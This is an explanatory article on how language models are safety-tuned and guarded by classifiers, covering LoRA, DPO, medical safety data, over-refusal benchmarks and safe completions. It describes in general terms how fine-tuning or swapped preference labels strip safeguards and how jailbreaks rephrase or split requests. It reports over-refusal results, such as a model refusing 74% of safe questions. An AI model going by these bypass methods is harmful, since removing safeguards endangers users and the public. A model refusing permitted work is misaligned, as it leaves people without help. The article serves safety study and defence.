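# Fine-tuning as a defence: safety training, guard classifiers, and why the same methods can weaken a system

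## What fine-tuning and guard classifiers are

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to make a model decline dangerous requests. Many also run a guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks what users send and how the main model responds. Both defences rely on ordinary machine-learning methods, which can also be used to undo them. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it to give harmful answers, and a customer who fine-tunes it only to get better summaries may weaken its safeguards without noticing.

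### Probabilities and parameters

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the standard description, in which the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

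The probabilities come from arithmetic on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. Their values are learned from data during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with older software, which relied on hand-written instructions. When a model declines to explain how to break into a house, it is usually because its parameters put a high probability on words of refusal after that sort of question, not because it looked up a rule against burglary. Changing the parameters can therefore change the model's tendency to refuse.

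Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, uses web-scale text to produce a model that continues text well. To make the model useful and teach it to refuse, developers then fine-tune it on example answers and also train it using people's ratings of answers. Fine-tuning on example answers is the simplest of these methods, and its mathematics can be written in one line.

### The training loss

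A training example is a pair: a request $x$ and an answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The training software measures how far the current model is from giving that answer, using a quantity known as the loss:

$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer's $t$-th token, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the same expression without the minus sign and maximise it over the whole dataset. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) uses a version divided by the number of tokens. Neither difference matters for what follows.

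Suppose the example answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6. The software calculates which small change to each parameter it may adjust would lower the loss, makes all the changes at once, and moves on to the next examples. If the probabilities later rise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43, and the model is far more likely to produce that answer. Its answers to similar requests will also have changed, because every request runs through the same parameters. Fine-tuning would be close to useless without this spill-over, since the purpose of training on five hundred questions is to change the model's answers to other questions too, but the spill-over also causes the side effects.

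If the question about breaking into a house is paired with a refusal, training makes the refusal more likely, and if it is paired with working instructions, training makes those more likely. The formula is the same in both cases and has no term for harm. Safety tuning is fine-tuning on examples of safe answers to risky requests, and its safety has to come from those examples.

The loss covers only the examples in the dataset, so fine-tuning on maths problems neither rewards the model for still refusing what it refused before nor penalises it for stopping. Developers can correct for this, but they have to choose to do so. *Guardrails in Logit Space* makes this point about forms of fine-tuning that need less compute, and adds a second term to the loss that penalises the model for drifting on certain safety-related tokens.

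### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory and storage. Hu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, needed 1.2 terabytes of memory, and that each tuned copy took up 350 gigabytes.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a compact correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. For such a matrix $W_0$, LoRA uses

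$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ four rows, the two together hold about 98,000. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins to move it. Applying this to some of GPT-3's matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training to 350 gigabytes and the file for each tuned version to 35 megabytes. The owner can also add $BA$ into the original weights afterwards, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the old one.

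So small a correction seems to be enough for most fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across several model sizes and found equal performance on small and medium datasets. LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. Even when the two methods perform equally well, the resulting models can differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave weight matrices with very different structure. LoRA's main effect on security is probably economic, because it lets people with modest hardware alter large models for any purpose.

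### Changing the model or checking its traffic

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a model trained only to follow instructions, as the open models of the time were, will follow malicious ones too. The paper's remedy was to mix risky requests with safe answers, mostly refusals, into the ordinary training data. This safety tuning makes the refusals part of the model's weights, so they go wherever the weights go. They are also spread through those weights, so an operator has no separate part to inspect or adjust. Tuning can go too far and cause over-refusal, in which the model rejects harmless questions such as the paper's example, "How can I kill weeds?"

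A guard classifier leaves the main model unchanged. It reads a request, an answer or both and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the software around it blocks the text or lets it pass. Since it only has to return labels, it can be small. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built one with 0.3 billion parameters and compared it with guards of 7 to 27 billion. They made it by fine-tuning an existing text model on labelled examples. For the basic safe-or-unsafe label, the loss is again a negative log probability, this time of the correct label.

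An operator can replace or tighten a guard classifier without changing the main model, which helps when a new kind of attack appears. But the classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, so anyone with a copy of the main model can run that copy without the classifier.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, similarly divides technical safeguards into those that developers apply in training and those they apply in deployment. Deployed monitors can also examine the model's internal computations or its written-out reasoning. Developers increasingly layer these safeguards, a strategy known as defence-in-depth.

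OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of this kind for a model with strong hacking abilities: trained refusals, then classifiers around the model, then detection of abuse after the fact. Suppose a user asks a system built this way for code to break into a hospital's network.

1. A classifier reads the request first. If the user has put it bluntly, the software probably stops it there. If the user has dressed it up as routine maintenance, it may pass.
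2. The main model receives the request, and its safety tuning makes a refusal likely. In OpenAI's own tests with disguised or manipulative hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. If the model starts to comply, a classifier reads the answer. A disguise in the request helps less at this point, since attack code tends to look like attack code however politely somebody asked for it. The software can cut the answer off.
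4. If that check fails too, the user has the code. The provider can still find the exchange in its records and close the account.

If 8.5% of such requests get past the model and the check on answers misses one in ten, fewer than one in a hundred would succeed, provided the two layers fail independently. But an attacker looks for a request that defeats every layer at once. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed against each layer in turn got through several layers. The combined figure is therefore a better estimate for careless misuse than for a determined adversary.

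### Errors, thresholds and jailbreaks

A guard classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that it flags, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Most classifiers compute a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and flag text that scores above a threshold set by the operator. Zaratiana and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5 for labelling types of harm and types of attack. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores perfectly separate harmful text from harmless text.

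When harmful requests are rare, even a low error rate can make most of a classifier's flags false alarms. Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. These numbers are invented, but any service whose users are mostly honest faces some version of this problem. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks with no apparent link to security.

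Trained refusals can fail in the same two ways as guard classifiers. Over-refusal corresponds to a false positive, and compliance with a harmful request corresponds to a false negative. Trained refusals have no threshold to adjust, so to shift the balance in the model itself, a developer has to train it again on a different mix of examples.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps sometimes works, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, in which attackers given ten attempts at one family of such attacks still succeeded about half the time. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has to work again in each conversation. A provider who notices it can also train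 the model against it or add it to a classifier's training examples. Harmful fine-tuning does change the parameters, and a plain request may then be enough.

### Who can fine-tune what

The developer of a model can change anything in it. For everyone else it depends on the form of access.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the customer uploads at least ten example requests and answers, then OpenAI updates the model's weights and lets the customer use the result. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The company is closing this service. On its published timeline, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can start no new training jobs from 6 January 2027, though models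 already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

Companies still offer hosted fine-tuning. Google Cloud offers it for its closed Gemini models, using a small adapter whose size the customer picks (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*). Thinking Machines opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to everyone in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a developer writes a script as if for a single processor, and Tinker spreads the work over many graphics cards.

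Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune it without going through a provider. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. Some hosted services also tune open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that tunes models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma and lets customers export the tuned weights and run them elsewhere. Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, for download and for tuning on Tinker at the same time, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

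Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because a customer's data changes the weights either way. The risks do seem closer, but not equal, because a provider that keeps the weights can inspect the training data, test the tuned model and switch it off. The original developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. Stanford HAI also stressed that these safeguards are not guaranteed to work.

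### Dual use in a method

Dual-use means useful for both protective and harmful ends. People mostly apply the term to knowledge and abilities. For example, detailed laboratory instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen can help a vaccine researcher but could also help an attacker. Because the hazard lies in the content, developers can at least try to find and withhold it, and some try to remove such material from their pretraining text.

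A training method has no content of that kind. The loss above contains nothing about pathogens or burglary, and the same few lines of code will train a model to refuse, to summarise court rulings or to help with a break-in. Keeping the method secret would achieve little, since it has been public for years, companies sell it as a service, and the people building safeguards need it as much as anyone. Controls have to apply instead to the examples, access to the parameters, and tests of the resulting model. The distinction between method and knowledge is less clear for the examples, because a file of detailed harmful answers is itself dangerous knowledge. The builders of a guard classifier may want such a file as a sample of what to flag, but with the labels removed it would work just as well for training a model to comply.

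## How training on safety examples reduces harmful answers

Safety tuning takes little computing time. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the model should refuse and turning those decisions into training examples, and any mistakes carry over into the model. Medicine is a useful example because researchers have published data and results for every step, and because a health assistant that refuses too much can also do harm.

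### The procedure for a health assistant

A company building a health assistant on top of a general language model first needs a written policy, because whoever writes the examples, whether a person or another model, has to know what counts as unsafe. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) takes its policy from the American Medical Association's nine Principles of Medical Ethics, which cover topics including honesty, confidentiality and responsibility to the patient. Under this policy, a request is harmful if it asks for help violating a principle, for instance by altering a health record to cover up a misdiagnosis.

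Those principles govern doctors, so most of the requests derived from them involve a doctor behaving badly. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from five risks to patients: harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and stigmatising language. By that standard, a model can give an unsafe answer to an innocent question about a rash, and refusing to answer would be a poor fix.

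Next the company collects risky requests. Han and colleagues got 900 of them by asking GPT-4 for questions that violate each principle. Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat declined to write any, so they jailbroke it and got 900 more. They checked the results by hand and showed samples to 25 doctors, who found a violation in 91% of the requests they judged. The doctors disagreed with one another about some of the remaining 9%, so even a careful policy will leave some cases unclear.

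The company also needs harmless look-alikes, questions that share the topic and wording of a risky request but deserve an answer. A look-alike for the request from the doctor hiding a misdiagnosis might ask how to properly correct an error in a patient's record. If the training data contains only the risky requests, the model can reduce its loss just as well by refusing anything about errors in records. Han and colleagues' training set had no look-alikes.

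The next step is to write the safe answers. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 decline each request with a brief explanation, then edited the inadequate answers. Shi and colleagues had a harder task because their answers had to be both safe and useful. They started with HealthCareMagic-100k, a public dataset of 100,000 medical questions and answers that other developers had already used for training. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated only 27.68% of the answers as relatively safe. The same model then rewrote 45,000 of them to remove the risk while keeping the medical content, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites. A company with no malicious intent would have trained its assistant on mostly unsafe answers if it had fine-tuned on the original dataset.

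The company mixes the safety examples with ordinary training data, so that the model also learns the job it is meant to do. Shi and colleagues control the balance with a single number, $\rho$, between 0 and 1:

$$L = \rho\, L_{\text{safety}} + (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{task}}$$

Each term on the right is the average training loss over one of the two datasets. At $\rho = 0$ the model learns only from ordinary medical answers, and at $\rho = 1$ only from safety examples. The training is ordinary fine-tuning, often with LoRA.

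The last step is to test the model on requests it did not see in training. Han and colleagues held back 900 of their 1,800 requests for this. The company should also test the model on ordinary medical questions and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test for harm alone. If the results are bad, the company changes the examples or the mix.

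### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* was an early demonstration that a small amount of such data can have a large effect. Bianchi and colleagues used three open models: Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion. They took 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. They took 2,000 safety questions from the AI company Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote safe replies, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed. GPT-3.5-turbo also turned each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The researchers then trained versions of each model on the 20,000 ordinary examples plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

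The researchers measured harm in three ways. A classifier trained on human ratings scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 4, and OpenAI's content moderation service scored it from 0 to 1. Two of them also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. The test requests included plainly malicious instructions, hate speech, and dangerous everyday advice such as blocking a car's exhaust pipe.

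In tests by Bianchi and colleagues, LLaMA trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with as few as 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which made up 2.4% to 4.8% of the training mix. The figure they emphasise is 3%. Results were similar across the three models.

Each automatic measure had a flaw. The classifier was trained only on provocations, and it often rated helpful answers to harmless questions as harmful. The pattern of results held when the researchers retrained it with 2,000 harmless examples. The researchers also acknowledge a bias in using OpenAI's service to judge models that had learned their refusals from an OpenAI model. The blind comparison had neither problem and its results agreed with the automatic measures, though it covered only 50 instructions per test.

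Training on safety examples hardly changed capability. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored on three standard tests of reading, science knowledge and physical common sense, and how often a judging model rated its answers above those of an older OpenAI model.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ (reading) | OpenBookQA (science) | PIQA (common sense) | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
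| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

Safety training also made the model too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues asked it 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model responded to more than half of these questions as if they were harmful. The standard tests in the table would not have revealed this because they contain few such questions. The researchers suspected that their training set had too few examples of this kind.

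The wording of the safety examples and the style of their answers also mattered. Models trained on safety data phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same material phrased as instructions, so the training carried over less well to new requests when the grammatical form changed. MPT-7b-chat, whose training data included Anthropic conversations in which the assistant often dodged the question, had learned to do the same and responded to many malicious requests by claiming not to understand them. It averaged 1.65 on the 0-to-4 harm scale, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA trained with 500 proper refusals.

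Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests for something harmful, and expected that skilled attackers could still jailbreak their models. A few hundred safety examples were enough to stop a model from answering these direct requests, which was a big improvement for open models in 2023.

### Models that reason before answering

LLaMA and Falcon answered at once, but many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning. This complicates safety tuning, because the examples now have to show the model how to reason as well as what to answer. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts. Training on short, standard refusals restores refusal but can make the model noticeably worse at reasoning, which one group of researchers called a "safety tax". Other attempts use a stronger model's long reasoning about safety as examples, or train on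 only about a thousand carefully filtered examples.

In a method called ThinkSafe, the model writes its own training examples. The researchers put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful request, record the model's reasoning and refusal, and use a guard classifier to discard unsafe responses. They then train the model on the request and refusal without the added instruction, so that it learns to refuse unprompted. López-Ávila and colleagues report that this reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, from about 26% to about 5.6% across three standard tests (9.14%, 0.32% and 7.35% individually). The trained model wrongly refused only 1.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Self-written examples probably help because they already match the model's style, so training has less to change besides the refusal.

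A model that writes its own training examples sometimes answers a harmful request even when told to refuse it. In López-Ávila and colleagues' data, this happened with 8,009 requests, or 19.88%. A simple pipeline would have dropped all of them, though they may be the requests on which the model most needs training. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. OpenAI gives a model the written safety policy along with the request, and records how the model reasons from the policy to an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the request, reasoning and answer with the policy text removed. The trained model learns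 to recall the relevant rules and apply them, which should help with requests unlike any in the training set.

### Preference training

All the examples so far show the model a good answer. In preference training, an example holds two answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, so the model also gets evidence about what to avoid. Developers used to do this in two stages, first training a separate model to predict people's preferences and then adjusting the language model to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate model. Their method, DPO, minimises the following loss:

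$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $P$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training began. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming one half. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

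Here, $m$ is the whole expression inside the large brackets. The loss falls as $m$ rises, and $m$ rises when the preferred answer $y_w$ gains probability relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. In safety tuning, $y_w$ might be a refusal and $y_l$ a set of working instructions.

Now swap the two answers. The request, the texts and the code stay as they were, but $m$ becomes $-m$, and training pushes the other way. The size of the push is visible in the gradient, the quantity that tells the software how to change the parameters. For the original pair, each training step moves the parameters in proportion to

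$$\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla \log P(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log P(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The part in large brackets is the direction that makes the refusal more likely and the instructions less likely. Swapping the answers reverses its sign and changes the factor in front to $\sigma(m)$. At the start of training the model equals its frozen copy, so $m$ is 0 and both factors are one half. So the first step on the swapped pair is the exact opposite of the first step on the original.

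Swapping the preference labels also reverses the end result, at least in the ideal case that Rafailov and colleagues analyse. Suppose a model can respond to a request only with a refusal or a set of instructions, and initially gives each half the time. If people prefer the refusal in nine comparisons out of ten and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model refuses 90% of the time. With every label swapped, it refuses 10% of the time. Real training is messier, but a developer who mixes up two columns in a data file could train a model to be dangerous, and the loss would fall as smoothly as it does with correct labels.

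Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarising, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well as the older two-stage method and was much simpler to run. It can be used for more than safety, because a pair of answers can record a preference for politeness or brevity as easily as for refusal.

### Results in medicine

Han and colleagues tested their medical safety examples on three open medical models that had no earlier safety training: Medalpaca 7B, Medalpaca 13B and Meditron 7B, where "B" means billions of parameters. GPT-3.5 rated each answer's compliance with a harmful request from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Training on 900 to 1,800 safety examples lowered the average score in every comparison, by 0.55 to 2.55 points.

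They also compared training on general safety examples, such as refusals to help with a kidnapping, with training on medical ones. On the medical requests written by GPT-4, the larger Medalpaca's score fell by 0.74 points after training on 900 general examples, by 1.41 after 900 medical ones, and by 1.72 after both sets. General examples helped, but much less than medical ones. The models did as well as before on four sets of medical exam questions.

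Han and colleagues did not test whether the tuned models refused harmless questions. The models' exam scores are a poor substitute, because nearly all the exam questions were multiple-choice and few resemble what a worried patient would ask. The study's scale also gives refusal the best score, which suits a request to fake a medical licence, but a patient who has taken too many tablets needs to be told where to get help. *CARES*, a 2025 benchmark, has over 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues used it and found that many leading models both complied with subtly rephrased harmful requests and refused safe ones with unusual wording.

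Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, asked newer models 1,100 dangerous medical questions, for example about covert poisoning, many of them presented as professional or forensic enquiries. A GPT-5 model judged the answers. Among closed models, GPT-5.3 answered unsafely 0.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7.8% and Grok-4.3 8.7%. As the two GPT models show, a company's newer model is not always safer. On questions that gave chemical or biological weapons a medical framing, Grok-4.3's rate was 75.5%. An average over ten categories can hide a rate that high, which is a good reason to report results by category.

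Open models varied more, depending heavily on how developers had trained them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general model, gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical model of the same family, did so 61.2% of the time, and most of its unsafe answers contained concrete, usable guidance. According to Shi and colleagues, its developers had used preference training as well as ordinary fine-tuning, so preference training alone does not guarantee safety. Another medical version of the same Meta model gave unsafe answers only 4.8% of the time, so medical training can evidently leave most safeguards intact, though it often doesn't.

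The evidence on UltraMedical conflicts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models for controlling a care robot, found that medical fine-tuning produced no significant overall safety gain and made several model families less safe, but consistently improved UltraMedical. Perhaps a model can learn caution about physical actions without learning to withhold dangerous information. A company choosing a medical model should test it on the intended task, because models may rank in the opposite order on another task.

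Shi and colleagues tried to build safety into a model during its medical training. In addition to their 25,000 clinician-reviewed answers, they had 25,000 candidate answers that no clinician had checked: 20,000 automatic rewrites and 5,000 high-risk originals. Their software gave each candidate a weight and trained a model on the reviewed answers and the weighted candidates together. Candidates that this model assigned a low probability tended to lose weight. The researchers then kept the candidates with the highest weights and trained a fresh model on these, along with the reviewed answers and 50,000 unscreened medical examples. An extra term in the loss spread the weights more evenly. In a non-medical test of an earlier selection method without this term, 5% of the candidates held 42% of the total weight, which made the others almost impossible to rank. Adding the term reduced that share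 to 13%.

On a test of patient safety, the resulting models gave safe answers more often than models trained with the best competing selection method, by 4.64 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.00 for Qwen3-8B. Clinicians agreed with the automatic judge on 88.8% of a sample. These gains are modest, and they came after a strong model had already rewritten tens of thousands of answers. The rewriting may well matter more than the selection. Raising $\rho$ improved safety but somewhat reduced medical capability, so the company in the example would still have to choose how much capability to give up for safety.

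### Measuring over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues took their harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, a test suite that checks whether models refuse safe requests. That version had ten questions of each of five types. Some use a word with a second, violent meaning, like shooting a photo, or a figure of speech, like killing time. Others ask about killing a harmless target, like weeds, or combine the language of discrimination with nonsense, such as asking why black olives are weaker than men. The full suite has 250 safe questions, and a model's over-refusal rate is the share of them it refuses.

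XSTest is small, and its questions are fairly obvious. López-Ávila and colleagues list several successors. OR-Bench generates large numbers of harmless requests that look toxic, SORRY-Bench varies topic and phrasing in fine steps, and FalseReject supplies training data for reducing refusals of harmless requests. These tests reveal whether a model reacts to alarming words, but a model could pass them and still refuse legitimate questions in a sensitive field. A hospital or a newspaper would therefore need test questions from its own work that look harmful but are harmless.

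Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to what they call refusal triggers, cues in the training data that come to set off a refusal. Only some of the words in a harmful request make it harmful, but the model sees all of them followed by a refusal. If every training request about poison ends in refusal, the model can learn to treat the word "poison" as a cue to refuse, and may then refuse a parent who asks about poison because their child has swallowed a berry. On this account, safety tuning works because refusal generalises beyond the training examples, and over-refusal is the same generalisation extending to harmless requests. Adding more refusals of the same kind would then strengthen the wrong cues along with the right ones, which fits what Bianchi and colleagues saw at 2,000 examples.

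### Refusing only part of a topic

The obvious remedy is to train on contrasting pairs. Each pair contains a harmful request with a refusal and a harmless request with a real answer, and the two requests share as much wording and subject matter as possible. The shared words then no longer predict a refusal, so the model has to rely on whatever differs between the requests, which is ideally the intent.

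López-Ávila and colleagues at Multiverse Computing tested this in September 2026 on a topic where harmful and acceptable requests are hard to tell apart. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same elections. A ready-made guard classifier could not have separated the two. The widely used Llama Guard 3 has an elections category, but it covers only false information about how elections work.

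López-Ávila and colleagues first trained the model on refusals alone, using about 40,000 of them. Refusal of manipulative political requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three general tests of harmful requests, most of them unrelated to politics, unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. However, the model also refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2%. It had apparently learned to refuse almost anything that sounded bad, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement on the harm tests reflects better judgement. The researchers acknowledge this and report the rates of unsafe responses and mistaken refusals together throughout.

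They then added harmless requests with real answers, using a different loss that penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities on these requests. Training therefore pushed the model to change on harmful requests and stay the same on harmless ones. With about 5,000 general harmless requests and answers written by another model, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2%. It was 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written the answers itself and a guard classifier had checked them, but slightly more responses were unsafe. The researchers changed both the writer and the checking, so either could be the cause.

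Contrasting pairs worked best close to the boundary. López-Ávila and colleagues tested 1,539 pairs that the model had not trained on, after adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data:

| Held-out political requests | Refused without the counterparts | Refused with them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (should answer) | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful (should refuse) | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model answered about 440 more harmless requests and about 64 more harmful ones. That looks like an excellent tradeoff for a civics tutor, but a developer worried about a rare, catastrophic request might not accept it, and the training method can't settle that choice. The evidence also comes from one topic and mostly from one model of modest size. López-Ávila and colleagues add that deciding where persuasion becomes harmful is a value judgement, which whoever deploys the model should make openly.

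### Safe completions

Even with a perfectly placed boundary, a model can only answer or refuse, and in medicine both can be wrong. Li and colleagues measured this by scoring whether responses gave safe and useful guidance as well as avoiding harm. Putting a guard classifier in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut unsafe responses to their dangerous questions from 1.6% to 0.1%, but it also cut the score for safe helpfulness from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The score fell because Llama had been declining and then pointing people towards proper care, while the classifier blocked them without offering any guidance.

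Requests with unclear intent cause a different problem. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like a dry engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second outright. Since both requests were for the same information, o3 should not have relied on a judgement about the user's intent.

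The alternative, safe completions, trains the model to judge its own answer rather than the user's request. OpenAI had to change its policy's test from whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a general overview of how thieves steal cars, but not a working procedure. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even where the information would otherwise be allowed.

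Training starts with fine-tuning on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that stays at a safe level of detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grading system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Imagine three answers to the pyrotechnics question. Full instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their score is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a score of 0.1. An answer that withholds the figures but explains the safety standards and where to find a licensed professional might get 0.6 and 1, for a score of 0.6, and training would favour it. With a plain sum, the full instructions would have scored 1, almost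 level with the bare refusal's 1.1, but with a product no amount of helpfulness makes up for a safety score of zero.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions, then tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on others, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crime. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. OpenAI also compared GPT-5, which it had trained to give safe completions, with o3. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

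Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, automatic graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A count of unsafe answers would not show this difference in severity, which may be the most important difference for the worst risks.

Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from OpenAI's scale, which gives every bare refusal the lowest mark. The human comparison is therefore better evidence. Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the two matched models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

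Safe completions depend heavily on the grading system. Training rewards the most helpful answer that the grader still accepts as safe, so the model will tend to give answers close to the limit of what the grader allows, and it learns to provide any detail that the grader wrongly considers harmless. The grader also judges each answer separately, so a patient user might combine several acceptable overviews to work out something that no single answer would have revealed. Yuan and colleagues did not test for this.

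Other researchers have since looked for ways to get constructive answers without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it is answering, so that the model still refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and a safer alternative. For example, a health assistant could decline to name a lethal dose and then give the number of a crisis line.

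## How a small model is trained to recognise harmful text

As with safety tuning, most of the work of making a guard classifier goes into preparing the examples. A single classifier may need hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and other language models now write and label many of them.

### From a written policy to a label

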